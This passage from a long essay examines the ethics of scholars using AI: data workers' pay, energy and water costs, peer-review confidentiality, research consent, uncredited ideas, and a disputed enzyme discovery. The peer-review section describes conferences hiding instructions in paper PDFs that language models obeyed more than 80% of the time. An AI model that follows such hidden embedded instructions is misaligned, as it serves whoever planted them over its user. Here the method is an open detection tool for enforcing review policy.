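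Testimony can still refute a general claim. If a company insists that it always pays for training time, one worker with a timesheet and a payslip can prove it wrong, but can't show how often it fails to pay. Testimony can also reveal problems that outsiders wouldn't think to ask about. Miceli and Dinika's *Data Workers' Inquiry* describes a project that, for this reason, gives data workers authority over research into their own jobs. According to Data Workers' Inquiry's *Papers and Reports*, the workers help to design the studies and interpret the results. Colleagues may tell them things they would hide from a professor, especially if they have signed non-disclosure agreements. Such a project is a good way to learn what can go wrong, but it can't reliably measure how many people are affected.

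Fairwork (2025), a project based in Oxford and Berlin, rates the online platforms through which many data workers find tasks. It gave each of 16 platforms a score out of ten covering pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and eight got two or fewer. Its evidence came from documents, managers and a survey of 776 workers in 100 countries, which Fairwork did not intend to be representative. A platform gets a point only if Fairwork finds proof that it meets a standard, so a low score may reflect missing evidence as well as bad treatment. Appen got three and Scale AI's Remotasks got two. Both companies told Silva that their workers now earn at least the local minimum wage.

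In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries about surveillance on Outlier, another Scale AI platform. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) relays Reuters' account of the complaints, which allege that up to 19 trackers recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Scale rejected the allegations and said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) notes that regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

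### Graduates who train models

As models have improved, developers have needed feedback from people with knowledge the models lack. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports the pay that recruiters now advertise to attorneys. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists underemployed writers, people who have lost corporate jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees among those who do such work, so a scholar may be using a model that a former classmate helped to train.

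Even well-paid work of this kind can be insecure. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes Katya, a former journalist with a postgraduate education who lost her marketing work to AI. A supplier called Mercor hired her to write questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria. She liked the work, but the project stopped without warning two days after she started, and nobody had told her whose model she was training.

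Conditions can also differ between people on the same project. The Nation (2025) reports that the contractor GlobalLogic recruited some of the raters of Google's AI through staffing agencies. After the agencies took their share, these workers earned about two thirds of what their colleagues did. Some people in the industry earn $1.32 an hour and others earn $400, so there is no typical wage that a scholar could use to judge a model.

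### Can a job be exploitative if it benefits the worker?

Many data workers choose the job because it is the best they can get. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that people can be exploited even by a deal they agree to and gain from. A driver stuck in a snowstorm may gladly pay ten times the usual price for a tow, yet the truck's owner has taken unfair advantage of him.

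A fair price for the work is harder to determine. Wertheimer uses the price people would pay in a competitive market, where nobody can profit from one person's special desperation. Sama's wages might pass this test, since Perrigo reports that the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52 an hour, not much more than the labellers took home. But the test seems too easy to pass when everyone looking for work is desperate. Jeremy Snyder argued in 2008 that employers owe the people who depend on them enough for a decent life, as far as the employers can afford it. By this standard, a wage can be exploitative even if every other employer in the city pays the same. This standard is better for data work because the buyers include some of the richest companies in the world.

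Defenders of low-paid jobs argue that OpenAI would have wronged nobody in Nairobi by hiring nobody there, and ask how hiring people could be worse if it left them better off. One answer is that someone who is free not to deal with another person may still have to treat him fairly if they do deal. A professor need not employ any research assistants, but if she employs two, she may not pay one of them half as much because he has a sick child and can't afford to refuse.

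Matt Zwolinski made a more practical objection in a 2007 article about sweatshops. He argued that outsiders who take away a worker's best option, however bad, usually leave her worse off. The events in Nairobi support him, since 1,108 people lost their jobs when Meta left. Silva describes a similar case at Appen, where workers on the project that became Gemini won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour, and Google ended the contract a year later. In both cases a single large client withdrew, which is very different from a few scholars cancelling their subscriptions. But a boycott big enough to change a company's behaviour might also cost its workers their jobs.

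Many of the workers don't want customers to leave. Respondents to the American survey valued working from home at flexible hours, especially those who were ill or disabled, and many wanted to stay if the pay and conditions improved. The case at Appen shows that organised workers can raise their pay, although they risk losing the contract. Exploitation is therefore a clearer reason to demand better wages, paid waiting time and psychological care than to refuse to use the tool.

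### Scholars as employers of crowd workers

Scholars paid strangers for small online tasks long before chatbots existed. Psychologists and economists recruit participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and computer scientists have used it to label data. University researchers relied on about 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers between 2008 and 2010 to build ImageNet, the image dataset that helped start the current AI boom.

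The pay was often very low. Kotaro Hara and colleagues tracked 2,676 Mechanical Turk workers across 3.8 million tasks and reported in 2018 that the median worker earned about $2 an hour. Only 4% earned more than the American federal minimum of $7.25. The result covers only workers who installed the team's recording software, and it depends on how one counts unpaid time, such as searching for tasks. In a survey reported by ICCR, a coalition of activist shareholders, 52% of Mechanical Turk workers said they earned $4.99 an hour or less. Fairwork gave Mechanical Turk no points in 2025. It gave five to Prolific, which specialises in research participants, but found no proof that most people there earn the local minimum wage.

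A researcher who has run cheap surveys for years but now refuses to use AI because of data workers' wages should explain why she treats the two cases differently. Her duty to her survey participants is more direct, because she sets their pay but can't set the data workers' wages. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) argues that the people who post tasks on crowdwork platforms are arguably the most influential group there, because both the workers and the platform depend on them.

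She can also check her own rates. A questionnaire that pays $2 and takes 15 minutes pays $8 an hour, or $6 if participants spend another five minutes finding it and qualifying for it. Fairwork paid everyone who answered its survey at least the British minimum wage, so decent pay is feasible, though it may mean a smaller sample.

### What one prompt uses

Estimates of AI's energy use depend heavily on what is counted. Google has published the most detailed figures of any large company. In August 2025, Cooper Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and caused emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide. They counted the AI chips, the rest of the computer, idle reserve machines, and cooling. Counting only the active chips would have given an energy figure of 0.10 watt-hours.

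Google's figures exclude training, the internet connection, the user's own device, and the water that power stations use. They also exclude generated images and video, and a median doesn't show how much the heaviest requests use. The emissions figure is lower because it counts clean energy that Google buys. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, 0.24 watt-hours would cause about 0.1 grams of emissions, three times the reported figure.

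The French company Mistral published much higher figures in July 2025, after a study with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environment agency. A 400-token answer from its Large 2 model caused 1.14 grams of emissions and used 45 millilitres of water. Mistral included the manufacture of its servers and other upstream effects, so the nearly fortyfold gap in emissions doesn't mean its model is forty times dirtier. Training the model and running it for 18 months caused about 20,400 tonnes of emissions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, but didn't explain how he got the figure.

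Physicists have more experience of measuring their computing. Di Bella, Bürger and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research*, describe German and international projects that give researchers an estimated footprint for each job they run. One cluster in Aachen also shows when the electricity supply is cleanest. They had not yet managed such detailed monitoring for training and running AI models. They also warn that people often do more computing when it becomes more efficient. Google said that its energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, yet its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023.

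### Long agent runs, laptops and flights

Scholars increasingly give a model a long task instead of a single question. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2025 that a typical question to GPT-4o used 0.3 watt-hours, but that one with 200 pages of text attached would use almost 40. An agent, a model that works through many steps on its own, may read and write that much several times over. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Couch estimated that his typical day with Anthropic's Claude Code used about 1.3 kilowatt-hours, as much as 4,400 ordinary queries. He based this on token counts from his own records and outsiders' estimates of the energy per token, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Newer models may also use very different amounts.

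The following comparison assumes that a laptop draws 50 watts and that the grid powering both the laptop and the agent emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour.

| Activity | Electricity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| One median Gemini text prompt (Google, 2025) | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g |
| An hour on a laptop | 50 Wh | 20 g |
| A heavy day with a coding agent (Couch, 2026) | 1,300 Wh | 0.5 kg |
| Transcribing the historian's 6,000 pages | 1,440 Wh at Google's rate | 0.2 kg at Google's rate, 7 kg at Mistral's |
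| A return flight from London to New York, economy class | Not applicable | Roughly 1,000 kg |

A page of handwriting may need more computing than a median text prompt, but even at ten times Google's figure, the whole collection would take only 14 kilowatt-hours. Typing it out by hand would take 2,000 hours, and the laptop alone would use 100 kilowatt-hours. With the commercial model, the historian would spend 300 hours on corrections, and her laptop would use 15 kilowatt-hours, though she would use it for something else in the time she saved. Even so, a scholar who avoids AI for the sake of the climate but flies to conferences has her priorities wrong.

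Running an open model on her own machine isn't necessarily cleaner. If her computer draws 300 watts and takes thirty seconds a page, it uses 15 kilowatt-hours, perhaps more than the company's data centre would. But she can measure this with a cheap plug-in meter instead of relying on a company's figures.

### What the neighbours get

Averages per prompt are useful for comparing activities, but they hide where the harm falls, including on people who live beside data centres. Di Bella and colleagues explain that a large experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN deliberately averages emissions over all its computing sites, because researchers would otherwise crowd onto the cleanest ones.

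In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The city released the figure only after a legal dispute with a newspaper. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI trained its Grok models in a data centre powered partly by gas turbines, which it began running in 2024 without air permits. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, near a mostly Black neighbourhood with a long history of industrial pollution. Local officials argued that temporary turbines didn't need permits, and in July 2025 the county approved 15 turbines. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, which makes it harder to supply everyone else.

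Only the Memphis case is specifically about AI. Google's servers in Oregon also handled searches and email, and Ireland's figure covers every kind of data centre. A litre of water also matters far more in a dry town than in a wet one, so the historian's litre and a half, calculated at Google's rate, could be trivial or mildly objectionable. She can't find out which because the company decides where to send her prompt.

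### Which costs belong to which tool

Gemini is the easiest model to connect with particular workers. GlobalLogic's raters worked on it, and Appen's workers helped to train it before Google stopped using the company. According to media reports that Silva cites, some of the GlobalLogic raters lost their jobs in 2025 after complaining about pay and conditions. The Kenyan payslips concern a filter that OpenAI commissioned in 2021, and the turbines concern Grok. Most other findings are about suppliers with several clients. Outlier's clients include Meta, OpenAI and Google, so an outsider can't tell which client's model benefited from a given hour of monitored work.

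Mawhorter's *Large Language Models and Labor* (2025) concludes that every big, free, easy-to-use model depends on intensely exploitative labour. It gives no figures, and the public record is not enough to establish this for every model or rule it out for any. A developer with no bad publicity may treat its workers well, or it may have made them sign stricter non-disclosure agreements, so a scholar who picks the model with the fewest scandals could be rewarding secrecy.

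Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen (2026), in *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?*, report that 419 qualitative researchers rejected generative AI for interpretive research, partly because of environmental harm and the exploitation of workers in poorer countries. The environmental objection is weak against transcribing a few thousand pages, but stronger against running agents all day or building another data centre in a dry town. The labour objection doesn't weaken in the same way, because using less electricity doesn't raise raters' wages.

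Karhu and colleagues also cite the reply that individual researchers can't be expected to resist a few powerful corporations, and that regulation and ethical alternatives are needed. In *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues pursue regulation by recommending changes to a draft international treaty on platform work. A treaty could protect workers no matter whose model they were training, even if, like Katya, they didn't know whose it was.

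## Confidential manuscripts, research participants and uncredited sources

Even if such a treaty won every data worker a decent wage and developers trained only on licensed text, a referee could still wrong an author by pasting their unpublished paper into the resulting model. Scholars owe duties directly to the people whose words and ideas they handle, even when the developer made the tool ethically. These duties are also easier to act on than worries about data workers' wages in Nairobi, because the scholar decides what to upload and can often ask the person concerned.

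### What a referee owes an author

Referees see a paper months before it is published and are expected to keep it confidential. In the editorial that Daily Nous discussed, Portmore gave two reasons why they shouldn't use AI to assess it. First, uploading the paper gives a copy to a company that may keep it and train on it, which breaches the confidentiality of peer review. Second, the editor has asked for the referee's independent judgment. Running a model on the referee's own computer would keep the paper confidential, but the referee could still end up relying on the model's assessment.

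Chappell accepts the second reason but not the first, because he thinks training threatens none of the interests that confidentiality protects. He has in mind a referee who asks a chatbot whether an objection is uncharitable or easy to answer, and he would love his own referees to do more of this before they submit their reports.

But his argument is only about training, and a company that holds a paper can use it in other ways. Easwaran, who worried that a company might want an early look at some authors' work, recalled that Uber had used its data to track journalists who criticised it. He also knew a cognitive scientist who was annoyed in January 2023 that he couldn't test ChatGPT without OpenAI seeing his experiments and perhaps training its next model on the same tasks. If a paper proposes a new test for machine consciousness, a company that sees the test early can prepare its model for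 it, which makes the test much less useful. Easwaran thought few philosophy papers were at risk. The proportion is probably higher in biology now that Anthropic has its own biology laboratory.

Chappell also argued that a promise not to share a paper "with others" doesn't cover software, since neither Microsoft Word nor a language model is a person. That is true of a program that runs on the referee's own computer, but a hosted chatbot sends the file to a company, and so potentially to the people who work there, as does cloud storage. Brian Weatherson pointed out, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, that moving a review between devices through the cloud raises confidentiality risks, while a model on the referee's own device raises none. Confidentiality depends on who gets a copy and what they may do with it, whether they get it through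 AI or some other way.

On this view, a university's contract with an AI company could provide enough protection. A commenter at Daily Nous asked Portmore about California State University, whose contract bars OpenAI from training on what university staff upload. Portmore answered "Perhaps" and added that referees themselves must make sure the controls are sufficient. This asks too much of referees. Keith Douglas, who works in computer security, explained that in the Canadian federal public service, executives classify the data and a specialist then works out how to protect it. A philosopher reviewing a paper on a deadline can do neither. The journal could name the services it trusts, just as it already chooses its submission system.

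The simplest way to respect authors is to ask them. According to its *Intro LLM Policy*, the machine learning conference ICML asked authors in 2026 whether they would allow reviewers limited help from a language model, and matched papers with reviewers accordingly. Anyone who demanded a review without AI for their own paper had to be willing to review without it too. Acceptable tools included institutional subscriptions, consumer accounts with training switched off, and models that reviewers ran themselves.

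Without such permission, a referee can run a model on her own machine, use a service the journal has approved, or review the paper without AI. If she has no time to read the paper, she should decline the invitation. Disclosing an upload in her report is honest, but the company that provides the model already has the paper by then.

### Referee reports that a model wrote

In the spring of 2026 a philosophy PhD student in the United States told Daily Nous about a rejected paper. One referee had written a long and fairly positive report, which the student appreciated until someone else remarked that it sounded like AI. A couple of online detectors then classified it as entirely machine-written. Their results are weak evidence, since a commenter called Mimo had run a manuscript written without AI through several detectors, which rated it 80% to 90% likely to be machine-written. Another commenter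 had better evidence from a fellow referee's report, which was about a completely different subject and seemed to be based on the paper's title alone. A third had twice seen reports by fellow referees that followed what looked like the same template, but hesitated to accuse a colleague on that basis. No journal confirmed the suspicion in any of these accounts.

Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) warns referees not to paste a suspicious manuscript into an AI detector, because that may itself breach confidentiality.

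Computer scientists found a much better method. The organisers of ICML, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how they caught reviewers who had agreed to use no AI at all:

1. They made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.
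3. They searched the finished reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match.

There are about 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer would hardly ever write the right two by accident. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews they checked.

The conference deleted 795 offending reviews by 506 people and removed 51 reviewers who had done this in more than half of their reviews. Each submission had to have one of its authors serve as a reviewer, and the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of the total, because that person was caught. This is hard on co-authors, some of whom must have lost a paper because of a review they had never seen, but it also gives research groups a reason to care how their members review.

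The trap catches only people who upload the PDF and copy out the answer. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could avoid detection by removing the instruction or rewording the review, and the method was publicly known for almost all of the review period. The true number of offenders was therefore probably much higher than the number caught. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a survey in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. Among those allowed limited help from a model, 36.5% admitted to exceeding the limit. Only 1,486 of some 17,000 reviewers answered, so these percentages may not hold for the rest.

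ICML also assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies at random. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, and reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. Since many people in both groups broke the rules, the experiment measures the effect of having a policy more than the effect of using AI. It provides little evidence that allowing some AI use would distort decisions or improve them. Authors who never agreed to the upload can still object to it, whatever its effect on decisions.

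Another conference, NeurIPS, bans reviewers from uploading papers, which it considers a breach of confidentiality. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that it also planted hidden instructions in papers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for NeurIPS, noticed one and at first rejected the paper, thinking its authors were trying to cheat. He later complained that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that peer review depends on. The committee told reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalise the authors, but it would not discuss details for fear of weakening the trap, and it gave no figures for how many people it had caught. ICML's trap caught hundreds of people who could have read about it beforehand, which suggests that NeurIPS did not need the secrecy. A public warning would have protected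 honest authors from reviewers who made Auer's mistake.

A third conference, ICLR, allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Pangram Labs, which sells an AI detector, classified about a fifth of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. The organisers used detectors only to decide which reviews to look at first. They left the judgment to senior reviewers and said people who had posted false claims or invented references might have their own papers rejected.

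Some philosophers think referees should use AI more. A commenter calling himself R.R. Urmason argued that a referee ought to use the most reliable available means of finding errors, and that this sometimes includes AI. Jessie Ewesmont replied that a senior colleague might also be better at finding errors, yet a referee may not pass the job to him. Urmason then changed "available" to "journal-compliant". His revised argument is much better, and in it he concedes the permissibility condition, since a tool's reliability now counts only after the referee has established that she may use it.

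Independence is harder to protect than confidentiality, because it depends on how the referee uses the model's answer. A referee who writes her assessment first and then asks an approved model to check it for unfair objections still gives the editor her own opinion. If she starts from the model's verdict, she may never learn what she would have concluded without it.

### Participants who agreed before chatbots existed

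Authors know roughly how peer review works and can complain to the editor. Research participants usually know much less about what happens to their words, and many signed consent forms years before ChatGPT was released.

Vague wording in an old consent form doesn't settle what participants agreed to. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University, most of them believing it was for diabetes research. The consent form mentioned "behavioral/medical disorders". When the donors learned that scientists had also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancient migrations, they sued, and in 2010 the university paid $700,000 and returned the blood. The later studies arguably fitted the form but went well beyond the research the donors thought they were supporting.

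AI transcription uses an interview for its original purpose but gives the recording to a new recipient. Suppose a sociologist interviewed nurses in 2015 about mistakes on their wards, and the consent form allowed "the research team and a professional transcriber" to hear the tapes. Using a transcription service that may not keep or reuse the recordings is close to what the nurses accepted. Using a free chatbot whose provider trains on uploads is not, because a human transcriber who kept copies for her own business would also have broken the agreement. If the form promised that only the interviewer would ever listen, the sociologist needs to ask the nurses again before sending the tapes to any person or company.

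Some data raise hardly any confidentiality problem. In *Automated Classification of Tutors' Dialogue Acts Using Generative AI*, He and Xu (2025) gave OpenAI's models 1,135 replies from an openly licensed dataset, and GPT-4's categories matched the human labels for 80% of them. The replies came from crowd workers pretending to teach and learn Italian, so nobody was confiding anything. Recordings of real pupils struggling with their lessons would raise a problem even under the same licence, because the right to license a dataset's copyright doesn't include the right to consent for the children in it.

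A researcher who runs a model on her own computer gives nobody new access to the material, so she rarely needs new consent for transcription. Processing without retention, in which a company returns the answer and stores nothing, offers nearly the same protection, but participants then have to rely on a promise between two parties they have never met.

Promises to delete data later are weaker still, because a court can demand any data that has been stored. In May 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. The order applied to ordinary accounts for about four months, but not to customers with zero-retention agreements, whose text OpenAI had never stored. The risk predates AI tools. Boston College promised former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland that it would keep their interviews secret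 until they died, but in 2011 prosecutors began demanding the tapes.

Local processing doesn't remove every risk. Models can memorise their training data, so a scholar who trains one on confidential interviews and then shares the weights may also be sharing passages from the interviews. A local model can also make people easier to identify. A reader may struggle to recognise someone mentioned once in each of nine interviews, but a program can quickly collect all nine mentions, which together could reveal who she is. Researchers should treat the resulting files as carefully as the recordings.

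### Library licences and the historian's letters

Libraries pay for many of the texts that scholars read, and some publishers' licences now forbid subscribers to put articles into AI tools. In the United States, such a licence can prohibit copying that fair use would allow. But in the European Union, a publisher can't use a contract to override the exception for text and data mining in scientific research, though it is unclear how far this exception covers uploads to a commercial chatbot. If a scholar ignores a licence, the publisher can suspend access for her whole university. Her duty to follow it is therefore largely to the librarians who signed the contract on her behalf and the colleagues who rely on it. She can meet this duty by asking the library which tools the licence allows, or by using an open-access copy with suitable terms.

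Many archives let visitors photograph documents for private study if they don't pass the copies on. A form written in 2010 won't cover whether uploading a photograph to a language model counts as passing it on, but an archivist can probably answer that within a week. The historian should ask in writing and describe exactly what the company would keep. The archive may have to consult the granddaughter, who donated the letters for historians to read and may have strong views about a technology company having them.

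If the archive and the granddaughter gave permission, the historian would still need to consider the people mentioned in the letters. Even a baby mentioned in a letter from the 1920s would now be at least 96, so the historian can identify a large group of letters that are unlikely to expose anyone living. The hidden illness is an exception because, if it was hereditary, a letter from 1926 might reveal something about a living great-grandchild.

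For the later letters, it is tempting to transcribe everything roughly on her own computer, search the result for words like "hospital" and "debt", and upload only the letters without them. The arithmetic is discouraging. The best model in the *METATR* comparison got 28.5% of handwritten characters wrong. If a local model did as well and its errors fell at random, the chance of a six-letter word coming through intact would be

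$$(1 - 0.285)^6 \approx 0.13.$$

The search would miss nearly seven occurrences in eight. Real errors come in clusters, and a search that tolerates misspellings would find more, but nobody should rely on it to protect a living woman's privacy. Checking by eye is safer, but at six minutes a letter it would take 200 hours. If three quarters of the letters turned out to be harmless, uploading those would save 300 of the 400 hours that the commercial model would save over the small one. After the 200 hours of checking, the researcher would be only 100 hours better off.

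| Letters | Commercial service that stores nothing | Model on her own computer |
|---|---|---|
| From the 1920s, with no sign of hereditary illness | Permissible if the archive agrees | Permissible |
| Later, about everyday matters | Permissible if the archive agrees, but she has to check each letter first | Permissible |
| Any date, revealing the secrets of people who may be alive | Only with the consent of those people | Permissible if she keeps the transcripts offline |

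If the archive's form forbids even local software, which would be unusual, the historian must ask for an exception or transcribe by hand. She also has to decide what to print, because publishing the woman's name and diagnosis can hurt the woman even if the transcript never left the historian's computer.

### Ideas that arrive without their source

The historian may also want help with her book's argument. She might ask a model why the family concealed its debts and get the elegant suggestion that emigrants hid their failures because relatives at home were planning to follow them. She could easily adopt this idea as her own, although another historian may have made the same argument in a Yiddish journal in 1975.

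Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, discuss a case much like this, about a forgotten 1975 paper by a scholar they call Smith. They describe three ways in which Smith's idea could reach someone who has never read her:

- **Direct input.** The user gives the model Smith's paper, or one that cites it, and doesn't read it properly. This is ordinary carelessness.
- **Retrieval.** The model searches the web or a database and finds the paper. A record of the source exists, at least in principle, so the failure to cite it can be corrected.
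- **Memory from training.** The idea comes from patterns in the model's weights. Neither the user nor the model may be able to trace it.

In the third case the user didn't intend to copy, but the new paper doesn't acknowledge Smith's influence. Earp and colleagues distinguish two wrongs in plagiarism, giving one person credit she hasn't earned and denying another person credit she has earned. Disclosing the use of AI addresses only the first, because a footnote thanking ChatGPT, even with every prompt attached, doesn't credit Smith. The missing credit also harms readers. If García found an error in Smith's argument in 1978 and Müller repaired it in 1981, scholars who don't know the idea is Smith's will have to rediscover both the error and the repair.

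Earp and colleagues admit that the connection to Smith is often uncertain. A model that repeats a verse from the Bible has almost certainly learned it from the Bible, but an idea that resembles one obscure article may be a coincidence. They think the wrong is clearer when the work is well known in its field, because a well-known work is more likely to have influenced the output.

The uncertainty may matter less for giving credit than they suppose. When two scholars reach the same idea independently, the later one is still expected to cite the earlier one once she learns of the earlier work, because citation records who said something first and doesn't require proof of influence. So the historian should cite the 1975 article if she finds it, whether or not the model was trained on it. AI does affect how hard she must look for earlier work, because she has some grounds for thinking an idea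 is hers when it comes to her while reading letters, but no such grounds when it comes from a program trained on a large part of the world's scholarship.

The same reasoning narrows what Earp and colleagues call a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody is to blame. They compare the model to a senior colleague who passes on Smith's idea after forgetting where he read it, though the colleague, unlike the model, can take some of the blame. But a scholar who knows that models repeat ideas without crediting them, and publishes without searching for a source, is negligent and can be blamed. If she searches properly and finds nothing, Smith has been unlucky, and she can correct the record when someone points out his article.

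Experiments suggest that the risk of uncredited borrowing is substantial. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in language technology to write and judge research ideas. The judges, who didn't know which ideas came from a model, rated the model's as more novel than the experts'. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi instead told 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled each of 50 AI-written research proposals. The experts judged that 24% of the proposals paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one, and the researchers who wrote those papers confirmed the matches. None of the matched proposals acknowledged its source, and automated plagiarism checkers did badly at detecting them.

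With only 50 proposals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. The proposals were all in one field and came from models that are now old. People told to look for copying may also find more of it, including in human proposals. But the contrast with the first experiment shows that an idea can seem new to an expert who isn't looking for its source. If each idea had a 24% chance of closely following an existing paper, a scholar who used five of them would have about a 75% chance of using at least one that did.

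Searching for the source would satisfy the duty in most cases. In the discussion of the *Ethics* policy, Fritz Allhoff suggested asking ChatGPT where an objection comes from and then reading the sources it names. Weltman doubted that ChatGPT could answer accurately. He is probably right that a model can't report what it learned an idea from, but it can look for earlier papers that contain the idea, which is what the scholar needs. The model that traced Newton's Latin to a French alchemist would be well suited to this search. The scholar still has to read what it finds, and should also search without AI or ask a specialist. If she can't do any of this, she can leave the idea out.

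Transcribing and translating raise fewer problems of credit, but if a correspondent quotes a well-known Yiddish poem, the model may reproduce a published English translation from its training data. The historian would then credit a translator's work to a machine, so she should look up any quoted verse.

### The Copenhagen enzymes

A discovery announced in September 2026 raised worries about both confidentiality and credit. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, the system it resembles, is a set of repeated DNA sequences in bacteria that led to a method of editing genes. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reported that about 950 copies of Claude had searched a DNA database. Nobody yet knew what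 the enzymes did.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that they had not published anything but had told Claude about their work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mestre first came across the enzymes, which his team nicknamed "jumbotrons", in 2022 in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. It also reports that the team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, that it had known about the repeats for more than a year, and that Mestre worried Anthropic had trained later models on what his team typed. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan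 enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that his main question was whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with some help from his team's work.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. In October he told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same and that he thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

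The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. A match alone proves little, because anyone can search public DNA databases, and two careful searches may well find the same oddity. The bioengineer Seth Shipman said that many people in the field already knew about these systems. That makes a leak from Copenhagen less necessary to explain the match, but it also makes the discovery less impressive. Anthropic's technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by an analysis that its scientists directed, so how much humans guided the discovery depends largely on the instructions given at the start.

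Anthropic's denial is firm, but outsiders can't check it. Since 2025 the company's consumer terms have allowed it to train on conversations if the user's settings permit. It would therefore help to know which accounts and settings the Copenhagen team used, and whether the denial covers every version of Claude involved. Anthropic could let an independent biologist examine the agents' instructions and logs, and let an auditor examine the training records.

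Anthropic does not need to wait for the result before giving credit. Scholars often acknowledge a colleague's unpublished work, and now that Anthropic knows about the Copenhagen team's work, it could add a sentence recognising it to the next version of its report without admitting to any copying. If the team can show dated notes from 2022, the case for doing so is strong.

Mestre's team was sharing its own findings, but a referee who had uploaded the manuscript would have taken the same risk for the team, with a company working on the same kind of problem. Easwaran's worry now looks plausible. Members of a research group can also expose each other to this risk, since a doctoral student who asks a chatbot to tidy up a joint draft uploads everyone's results. Before the first draft, the group should agree on which tools its members may use.

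## What research rules say and what scholars do

A research group that wants to agree on its tools can start from existing customs. Scholars already cite texts, thank advisers, name paid helpers and describe their instruments. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, guidance from a committee of medical journal editors, says authors should acknowledge people who supervised the research group or helped with writing, editing or proofreading, but not list them as authors. ALLEA's *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), written by a federation of academies, says the same of collaborators, assistants and funders. It groups AI with paid outside services and says researchers should report both in a way that helps others check or repeat the work.

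These customs have different purposes. A citation gives credit and shows readers where to check a claim. Researchers name the microscope they used so that another laboratory can repeat the measurement, not to give the microscope credit. Much of the argument over how to report AI is therefore about which older resource it resembles.

The customs are also limited in that they apply only after the scholar has used the resource. A professor who thanks her research assistant in a preface has done what custom requires, even if she never paid him. Archaeologists' policies on looted objects are unusual because they make publication depend on how someone obtained the object.

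### Is a chatbot like an adviser?

When Portmore first proposed rules for *Ethics*, he wanted authors to say which AI tools they had used and how, to put borrowed wording in quotation marks, and to acknowledge even light editing by ChatGPT. Weatherson objected in the comments at Daily Nous that this asked too much. He pointed out that most papers come from graduate students or recent graduates, whose advisers have given them a lot of feedback. They thank the adviser in general terms, but they don't put a sentence the adviser reworded in quotation marks and cite the date of the meeting. The rules would make sense only if these authors should also spell out what their advisers contributed, or if a chatbot's advice differs in kind from an adviser's. Weatherson found both views reasonable but accepted neither.

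Matt L, another commenter, supported a stricter standard for all authors. On this view, an author who takes a specific objection from someone should already say so in a footnote, and a general thanks is enough only for general help or when the author can't remember who suggested what. Kimberly thought chatbots differ from advisers because a student has to interpret an adviser's comments and turn them into prose, while a chatbot can supply the finished text. Weatherson agreed about whole paragraphs, but thought smaller uses differed only in degree from using a spell checker.

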